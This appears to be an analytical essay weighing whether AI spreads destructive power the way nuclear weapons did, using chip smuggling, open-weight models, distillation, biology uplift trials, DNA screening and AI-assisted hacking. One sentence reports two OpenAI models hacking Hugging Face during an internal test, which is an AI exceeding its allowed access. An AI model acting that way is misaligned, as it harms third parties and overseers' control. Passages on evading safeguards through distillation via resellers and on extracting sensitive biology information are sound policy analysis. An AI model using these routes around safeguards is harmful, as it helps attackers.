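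Many of these chips have not arrived. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, because the Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the previous quarter. For a while, China was keeping out chips that the United States was willing to sell. A government may loosen control of an input to make money from it, or tighten control to avoid depending on a rival, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

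### How many chips get through

Smugglers usually exploit legal trade with a third country. In the California case, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, of telling manufacturers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. They allege that he then used freight companies to send the servers on to China. A packing list showed the 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. The indictment alleges that soon afterwards an associate emailed a Malaysian official that all of them had gone to China.

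The whole scheme was allegedly worth over $300 million. At the price of those 27 servers, that would buy about 8,500 H100s, a small part of the total smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power China had. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

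Customs records also suggest that many chips get past export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American government has charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is under criminal investigation, but the announcement of the investigation mentioned no charges against it.

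All the weapons-usable uranium and plutonium that police are known to have seized adds up to less than one bomb's worth, while smuggled chips may make up a third of a large country's supply. Chip controls are far weaker than fissile material controls at denying an input to a determined state, but they may still keep China behind. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, which is as much computing power as Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026. Having fewer chips than a rival matters more than having fewer bombs because, as Castex argued, a few bombs are enough to deter.

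### China's own chips

China is the only country under these controls that seems likely to replace the Western supply chain. Its chips' specifications are catching up, according to Epoch AI, but American controls on chipmaking equipment make the chips expensive to produce in the enormous numbers that leading models need. Their software is also unstable and poorly documented, so engineers lose time on problems they would not have with Nvidia's.

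McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, can't catch up with Nvidia and that the export controls should stay. Nvidia says Huawei has progressed so far that Chinese buyers no longer need to smuggle Nvidia's products. The smuggling makes that hard to believe, since people don't usually risk prison to import something they can buy at home. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and banned from export to China. His post is weaker evidence than the customs records.

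### Who can't train what

Whether chips are a barrier depends on who wants to train a model and how capable it has to be. The table is a rough judgement based on prices and rules in late 2026.

| Who | A model among the world's best | A small or specialised model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled person | No | Yes, on a few bought or rented chips | Money |
| An ordinary company or a rich armed group | No | Yes | Money and staff |
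| Most states | Not without a huge effort and imported chips | Yes | Money, staff and, for some, licences |
| China | Close to the best, at extra cost | Yes | Too few advanced chips |
| The largest American technology companies | Yes | Yes | Cost and electricity |

Premise 4 is currently false for the leading models. Training one takes more advanced chips than any small group can afford, and only a few companies can supply them. The premise is true for small and specialised models, which need chips that cost no more than ordinary business equipment. The models in between are the hardest to judge, because more of them come within a small group's reach every year.

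Export controls do little to stop such a group. The November rule applies to customers mainly based on where they or their owners are headquartered, and it doesn't cover anyone who uses less than the set amount. A group that rented chips through an ordinary company in an unrestricted country might not attract attention. The main obstacle would be cost, but Aum Shinrikyo may have been rich enough to buy several clusters of 758 H100s. The cult would also have needed people who could train a model. They would probably have been easier to recruit than centrifuge engineers, because universities teach the skill openly and thousands of companies hire for it.

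## Whether trained models can be kept from spreading

A group that can't afford to train a leading model could still run someone else's. Governments have mostly prevented the nuclear equivalent, buying or stealing weapons-grade uranium. But a bomb uses up its uranium, while a model's weights can be copied exactly and reused indefinitely. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts the rare materials needed for fission with AI models, which "spread cheaply once weights are released".

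### Open release, theft and distillation

When model weights spread, it is usually because the developer published them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and by September anyone could also download Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains that a developer can't reverse this decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody is watching. They can also run the model without sending their data to anyone, which is useful to a hospital or a bank.

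Thieves could copy model weights that a developer wants to keep private. When Leonid Smirnov stole one and a half kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian institute, the institute could have detected the loss by weighing what was left. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer would need records of what had left its network to detect the theft. No developer of a leading closed model has publicly confirmed such a theft, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. The best-known leak was in 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers.

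Companies that store models get hacked. In July 2026 two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, during one of OpenAI's internal tests, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*. The files are large but manageable. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so they would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours.

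Distillation doesn't require a model's weights. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The technique is standard, but in September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of using it on an industrial scale to copy American models without permission. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent their requests through resellers that hid where the requests came from.

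The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, calls this claim "asserted, and unshown". Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the American government has its own reasons to attribute Chinese progress to copying. The practice is not limited to China. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

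The data a copier needs can be cheap. AISI paid about $85 per 100 million tokens when it tested a leading Claude model. At that rate, ten billion tokens would cost $8,500. Text a model writes costs more than text it reads, but even at thirty times that rate the total would be about $255,000. The copier also has to pay for its own training, and the agencies argue that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it took.

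Developers can look for accounts that run day and night without the breaks a person would take, and can make their models' answers less useful for training other models. They can also switch suspicious accounts to a weaker model without telling the users, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest company whose software runs overnight might look much the same, so developers with strict defences would lose some legitimate customers.

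### How far behind open models are

The frontier lag is the time between the best model reaching a capability and a widely available model matching it. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson estimated for Epoch AI that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, they found, for each day up to 28 May, the last date on which that day's best open model would have roughly matched the best model of any kind.

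Their definition of level is generous. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If they had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

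Followers also seem to need much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one-eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models scored within two points of each other. Distillation could explain part of the reduction in computing power, but so could better training methods.

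Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones underestimate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction would increase Epoch's figure from four months to nearly eight. But private testers often run open models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly can make it look worse than it is.

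In July 2026 AISI published an estimate for hacking alone. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It also ran simulated attacks on computer networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

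AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. It treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls in one, AISI also can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Unlike well-protected real networks, the simulated ones have no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its results may slightly understate what they can do. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap is no narrower than AISI's longer estimate, though the two use different tests.

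Mozilla compared open and closed models by how long a task, measured in human working time, they can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla found open models about 4.4 months behind, with the task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about fifteen months. That seems unlikely if open models progress partly by copying closed ones, so the rates are probably a poor guide beyond the near future.

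### The hardware to run a copy

Someone with a copy of a trained model still needs chips to run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier. The comparison, described in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, used four measures, including a set of difficult science questions and a ranking based on users' votes. Small models are more likely to be tuned to such tests, so Epoch thought the real lag might be somewhat longer.

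More recent figures suggest that the best open models no longer fit on small machines. In a chart from Mozilla's September 2026 report, the best open model that fits on one chip scores 23 points below the top, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 below, according to Tom's Hardware. Even a model that fits on one chip may need more than a gaming card. Inkling-Small, a strong small model, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory and runs on a B300, a chip for data centres. Mozilla recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3, which its report describes as open but not runnable by most people who have it.

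This is a real obstacle to an individual but not to a rich group. At about $35,000 per chip, the price in the California smuggling case, 64 chips would cost $2.2 million. That is about a ninth of Kemp's estimate for a small centrifuge plant, and the order would fall far below the American limit of roughly 758 H100s. The buyer could also start using the system once an engineer had set it up, whereas the owner of a centrifuge plant would still face years of enrichment.

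Renting is much cheaper. AISI estimates that one attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A company that hosts an open model can monitor how customers use it and refuse to serve them, much as a closed developer can. But customers can choose among many hosts, including some that promise to keep no record of requests. The size of the largest models therefore lets governments supervise their use only if they supervise the hosts, and only when users can't buy their own chips.

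### How this differs from Khan's trade

A.Q. Khan's network sold Libya drawings and components, but Libya had few people who could turn them into a working plant. An AI model's weights already contain much of the skill that went into making it, so an engineer who has them and enough chips can get the same performance from the model as its developer does. Running a model like Kimi K3, whose file comes in 96 parts and has to run across dozens of chips, takes some skill, but far less than training it did.

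Khan's network was also easier to stop, because his customers lost their source when it shut down. Arresting everyone at Moonshot would not remove any copies of Kimi K3, but it would prevent the next Kimi model, and the existing copies would fall further behind newer models every month. Montgomery's advice to go after the hub could therefore still limit which models people can get in future.

The comparison fails because the buyer of an enrichment plant can make material for one bomb after another and no longer needs the seller. A copied model can answer questions indefinitely, but its holder needs chips, data and staff to train a better one, so copied weights are closer to finished bomb material. Distillation is more like Khan's trade, because the copier gets help but still has to build the model. Enough highly enriched uranium is also dangerous in any violent group's hands, while a model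 may turn out to be of little use to one.

Khan or his protectors could also decide whom to supply, and every confirmed customer was a state. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who downloads them, so an armed group can get the same file as the researchers and small businesses the developer may have meant to help.

### Capabilities that developers hold back

Developers withhold some of their models' capabilities from the public. OpenAI limits the full hacking capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models, including Claude Mythos 5, for approved users, and created Fable to bring some of their capabilities to the public. ORF Middle East estimates that a few hundred organisations have access to the most cyber-capable American models.

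Holding a capability back also makes it harder to distil, since a copier can learn only from the answers it gets. This may be part of why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other things. British and American government testers gave it 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs the code in web pages in Chrome, and measured how far it got towards exploiting each one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest levels. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable's answers, those answers would have contained few good examples of the skills Anthropic was withholding.

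The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a similar gap with the earlier model, GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open model at its release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Neither result means that open models will stay behind at hacking. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded came in April 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a preview version of Mythos, and AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will repeat them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so it already helps as far as its abilities allow.

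Restricting access also leaves out defenders. ORF Middle East points out that nobody drawing up a list of approved organisations can anticipate who will be attacked next. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, because a technology company can adopt a new defensive tool much faster than most hospitals can.

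### Whether a lag delays equalization or prevents it

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) drew the same distinction for models that need less data.

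In their example, a large investor is the first to reach some capability, X. Training then becomes cheaper until a second developer with a moderate budget can reach X too. This is the access effect, which spreads X to more people. By then the large investor has much better capabilities, and the performance effect helps keep it ahead.

The example assumes that everyone trains their own model, so the second developer must wait for costs to fall. If training costs fall threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget waits about two years, and one with a thousandth waits more than six. A published model shortens the wait to between four and eight months by most of the estimates above, and someone else pays for the training.

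Small groups that stay a fixed time behind the leaders do not catch up. The table shows how much longer a task the leader's model could handle than the follower's, using Mozilla's figure that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months.

| What the follower uses | Lag | Leader's task length compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| The best open model, for general work | 4 months | 1.7 times |
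| The best open model, for hacking | 7 months | 2.4 times |
| A model on one gaming card | 12 months | 4.5 times |

These ratios stay the same as long as the lag and the doubling time do, even as everyone's models improve. So a small group could do more every year without gaining on a state that has the best model. The ratios compare task lengths, not power, and many governments use the same public models as everyone else. But the table shows why wider access to models doesn't necessarily make small groups and states more equal.

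How much the leader's advantage matters depends on what the follower wants to do. If an attacker is searching a bank's software for flaws, a better model lets the bank find and fix them first. A lead in nuclear weapons matters less if, as Castex argued, a few bombs are enough to deter. If some AI capability works the same way, a group that acquires it doesn't need to match the leaders, and the lag only affects when the group acquires it.

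The delay is useful if defenders can finish their work before it ends. AISI calls it a window in which those with access to the best closed models can prepare. A software company can often fix a flaw within a few months, though its customers may be slow to install the update. Developing a vaccine and giving it to most of the world's people would probably take longer. A lag of four to seven months would therefore help much more against hacking than against a new disease.

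To prevent a capability from spreading, rather than just delay its spread, every developer that has it would need to keep its model weights private and secure. Some developers already keep weights private for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's list shows that Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models but offers others only as an online service, and that Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026 after publishing those of its Llama models. But the capability would spread if even one company that had it published its weights, and the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk don't cover open models, according to The Next Web.

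Premise 4 is therefore true of the capabilities in published models, which small groups can already get and no government can take back. For now, it is false of the capabilities that only a few closed models have, because the handful of companies that make those models can withhold them. The cost of chips helps keep the number of such companies small. As training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to make these models, and the capabilities will stay out of small groups' reach only if every company decides not to publish.

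## What AI adds to the power of a small group

The argument's fifth premise is that a group that downloads a capable model gains power comparable to the bomb's. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that AI gives even states that kind of power. A state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and they think even the oldest and simplest design has enormous effects on international politics. An old bomb can still deter an invasion, for example. AI seems to them more like aircraft carriers or electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform, so an old model may be of little use against a newer one.

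They allow for one exception, which they call ambiguous and unproven. A future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage just for being first. That creator would probably be a large company or a state, because nobody else can afford to train the leading models.

### Uses with a threshold

Some uses of AI are like the bomb in that a model only has to be good enough for the task. If a criminal can clone a voice well enough to fool someone's grandmother, it doesn't matter that her bank has a better voice model. But the software that steers a fighter drone has to beat the other side's software.

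How hard it is to hack a target depends partly on whether its defenses keep improving. A clinic that hasn't updated its server in five years still has the same flaws, so an attacker can wait until a free AI model is good enough to find one. A bank that tests its own software with each new model keeps making the attacker's job harder.

The delay before open models catch up with the leading closed models therefore protects the bank better than the clinic. Of the uses that might have a threshold, the most serious is helping someone make a disease. Researchers have tested fairly carefully how much AI helps novices in biology.

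### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it.

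Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much language models help novices with biology tasks done at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions, sometimes with several leading models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with the models or without. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, participants with the models beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

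AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. According to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22 percent on a test about virology experiments that had gone wrong, novices using models averaged 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. Novices who can't tell good answers from bad ones may reject the good ones.

Answering questions about laboratory work is also very different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these people, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models, with the safety filters off, as well as the internet, while the other 76 had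 only the internet. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The models made no visible difference to this measure, and far fewer people succeeded than anyone had expected. But with only nine successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

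Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped moderately or not at all, but probably much less than they did on the computer-based tasks. Participants with models got further through most of the procedures and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows good technique.

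Bad advice caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks. One task began with a planning step done entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 participants with models who got that far had planned correctly, but the second review found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve finished the task, which is 21 percent of the 56 but 41 percent of the 29.

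Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 participants had had a workable plan and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Even so, the trial is weak evidence about what novices could do with current models.

Newer models still have trouble with the judgement that laboratory work requires. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), five leading models read the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and had to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that a model had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give. These results are early, because each model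 had only one try per task and the test comes from a company that works on AI for biology.

Lack of laboratory experience may never have been much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. The trial gives their argument some support. Hardly anyone finished the core tasks, but 55 percent of those with only the internet learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher.

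Even modest uplift would matter if enough people could almost do the work already. If 1,000 people could make a weapon and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year, the chance of an attack that year would be about 10 percent. If AI multiplied the number of people able to make it by 1.42, the chance would rise to 13 percent. If AI multiplied it by 2.62, the top of the trial's range, the chance would rise to 23 percent. These figures apply the trial's estimate for one task to a whole project, so they only illustrate how the risk would grow.

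### DNA orders as a checkpoint

A biological design can't have a physical effect until someone makes it. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria but can't infect people. They made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*.

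eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, doubts that the results were very new. The researchers had given the AI extra training on thousands of relatives of the virus they started from. eukaryote compares this to training a language model on many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* and then asking it for a poem about a man who kills an albatross. However original the designs were, people in a laboratory had to turn each one into physical DNA to find out whether it worked.

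Many laboratories order their DNA from companies, so those companies can check what they are making and for whom. These checks were voluntary for years. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how the United States has moved towards requiring them by law, and notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. On 5 November 2026 the American government published a policy that requires federally funded researchers to get synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days.

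Several American experts welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but pointed out gaps, according to a *Science* report summarised in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that researchers without federal funding are exempt. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that the policy applies only in the United States and omits the many desktop DNA synthesisers already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure whether the agency in charge would get enough money to do the job.

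Congress could extend the DNA screening rules from federal grantees to everyone else, and the text for doing so already exists, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt the American rules anyway to keep their American customers.

Synthetic DNA is a much weaker chokepoint than fissile material. It has many lawful uses, and some routes to a dangerous organism don't need it. Living things also copy themselves, so a single mistake by a DNA supplier could be enough for an attack of any size, whereas a government that loses 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium has lost enough for about one bomb. Screening is still worth having because avoiding it takes skill and novices have little, though it would do less to stop a trained biologist.

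### Hacking

A hacker needs no scarce material, only a model, an owned or rented computer, and a target with a flaw. AISI estimated that one simulated network attack cost $46, so $10,000 would pay for about 217 attempts. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 89 percent. A group trying to steal uranium might get one attempt before the police arrived. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, though, so a well-run bank would probably be much harder to break into.

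Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though Claude's output included passwords that didn't work and public information labelled as secret.

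Both reports come from the company that sells the tool, and nobody knows how many people have tried the same thing with an open model on their own chips.

One person with a model did work that might once have taken a team, which is some evidence that AI narrows the gap between small and large actors. But the Chinese hackers had the same tool and could do more with the results. A government can have intelligence officers read stolen documents for years and can protect its hackers from arrest. A lone criminal usually has to make money from the data before the police find him.

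### What AI changes for the bomb

AI can do least for a group that wants a nuclear weapon. A model may be able to explain how centrifuges work, but someone still has to do about 5,000 SWU of enrichment on more than five tonnes of natural uranium. *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (National Academies, 2024) also describes material as a bigger barrier than expertise. It mostly discusses AI as a source of false information, which could lead people to ignore life-saving instructions after an attack.

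Developers seem to have reached a similar view of the risks. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI listed biological and chemical weapons among the dangers that could require safeguards before a release, but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research. Anthropic kept all four kinds of weapon in one category. That year it also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, on software that flags suspicious questions about nuclear technology.

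AI could help more with the earlier step of making the fissile material. Good advice might replace some of the engineers a centrifuge plant needs, leaving fewer people who could reveal the project. Herzog and David Allison, writing about states, expect language models to help design centrifuge cascades and reactors. Combined with 3D printing, AI might also let a country make parts it would otherwise have to import under export controls.

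AI can also help find secret plants by searching satellite images for suspicious buildings, and customs and financial records for suspicious purchases. But Herzog and Allison think the tools for hiding them may improve faster. Companies keep making their models better at science because customers pay for it, while governments have usually improved detection only after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

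The model gives each side a score that changes over time, P for the ability to hide a programme and D for the ability to find one. The chance of detection depends on the gap, P − D. The searchers start well ahead, with D at 50 and P at 20. P then grows along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120, because even perfect advice can't remove the need for material or change the physics. In the slowest-growth case considered, P overtakes D after just over six years.

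The table gives the chance that at least one secret weapons programme escapes detection within ten years. The estimates assume that ten capable states each have a 0.5 percent chance of starting a programme in a given year, and that this rate can rise as much as fourfold once hiding a programme becomes much easier.

| How fast the tools for hiding improve at first | With ordinary upgrades to detection | With large, early upgrades |
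|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubling every 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Herzog and Allison use the model to compare policies, not to make predictions, and they chose many of its numbers because they seemed plausible. The 76 percent depends heavily on the assumption that more states would try once hiding became easy. Without that assumption, the figure is 33 percent. The comparison between columns is more useful. It suggests that improving detection early is worthwhile but may not be enough if AI improves very quickly.

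The model covers ten states and no small groups. A small group with an excellent AI adviser would still need uranium and somewhere safe to enrich it. AI might help a country such as Libya use what it bought from A.Q. Khan, which would make states more equal with one another.

### The same models in larger hands

Anyone can download the same open model, but a large organisation can run far more copies. Each installation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips. The November export rule's limit of 758 H100s would be enough for eleven installations. The chips Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s, would be enough for about 31,000. The comparison is rough because chips differ, but a group that could afford only one or two installations would be vastly outnumbered.

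Defenders can use AI to find flaws in software before an attacker does, and running more searches improves their chances. If both sides use the same model and the defenders make k searches for every one the attacker makes, the defenders find any given flaw first with probability k/(k + 1).

| Defenders' searches for each search by the attacker | Flaws the attacker finds first, on average | Chance that the attacker finds at least one first |
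|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 9 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 99 | 1 | 63% |
| 999 | 0.1 | 10% |

Even with 99 times as many searches as the attacker, the defenders will probably miss something. If the attacker needs only one flaw, it has good odds against an opponent that much larger. This is the usual argument that attackers have the advantage over defenders.

The table also leaves out what happens once defenders have found and fixed all 100 flaws. The attacker then has nothing left to find until someone writes new code. Many attacks also need several flaws in a row, which helps the defenders. But a fix protects only those who install it, and the clinic with the five-year-old server won't. AI may therefore make large technology companies safer than they are now and leave small organisations more exposed.

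A new disease is harder to defend against, but governments and companies still have the most money to spend. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in November 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. No armed group could afford a similar lab, but an attacker wouldn't need one, because he could choose a single disease and when to release it. The lab would have to prepare for many diseases, and a vaccine would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured, however quickly AI designed it.

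The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard will be enough. It recommends restricting access to dangerous capabilities, screening the ingredients, looking for misuse, and preparing to deter and respond to attacks. Gronvall likewise wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

### Who can do more with it

AI may spread the power to destroy while concentrating the power to rule. A government already has tax records, cameras, police and courts, but it has never had enough people to read all the records and watch all the cameras. AI can do much of that work. A small group with the same model has no cameras to watch or police to send. Large companies are in a similar position to governments because they have data on millions of customers and can use AI to decide what those customers see and pay.

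On this view, AI adds most to the power of whoever already has the other things that power requires. The objection is that small groups lack skilled staff, and AI supplies them cheaply. If a group of ten adds AI agents that do the work of ninety people, it can do ten times as much. A ministry with 10,000 employees would gain little from the same agents, but it could probably afford enough to do the work of 90,000 people, and the ratio between its capacity and the group's would then be the same as before.

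So small groups gain most from AI in tasks where extra size stops helping beyond some point. Many such uses are harmless or good. A tenants' association doesn't need a better lawyer than its landlord's to find out that a rent increase is illegal. Horowitz and Kahn also raise the possibility that open models a little behind the best will be good enough for most business, crime and basic military work. If so, a small group would lose little by not having the newest model.

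Nuclear weapons let weak states deter strong ones, but AI is poorly suited to deterrence. A country can test a nuclear weapon in public and still have a weapon its enemies can't stop. A hacker who proves he can get into a power grid alerts its owners to look for a flaw. An engineered disease would stay dangerous after a warning, but it might also kill the people a group using it claims to be fighting for.

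Premise 5 is therefore partly true of the ability to do harm. It is best supported for hacking, where a single criminal has already used AI to attack many organisations, and it is still uncertain for biology. There is little evidence that it holds for deterrence. No small group is known to have used AI to make a state back down, as Gallois thought France could do to the Soviet Union with a few bombs.
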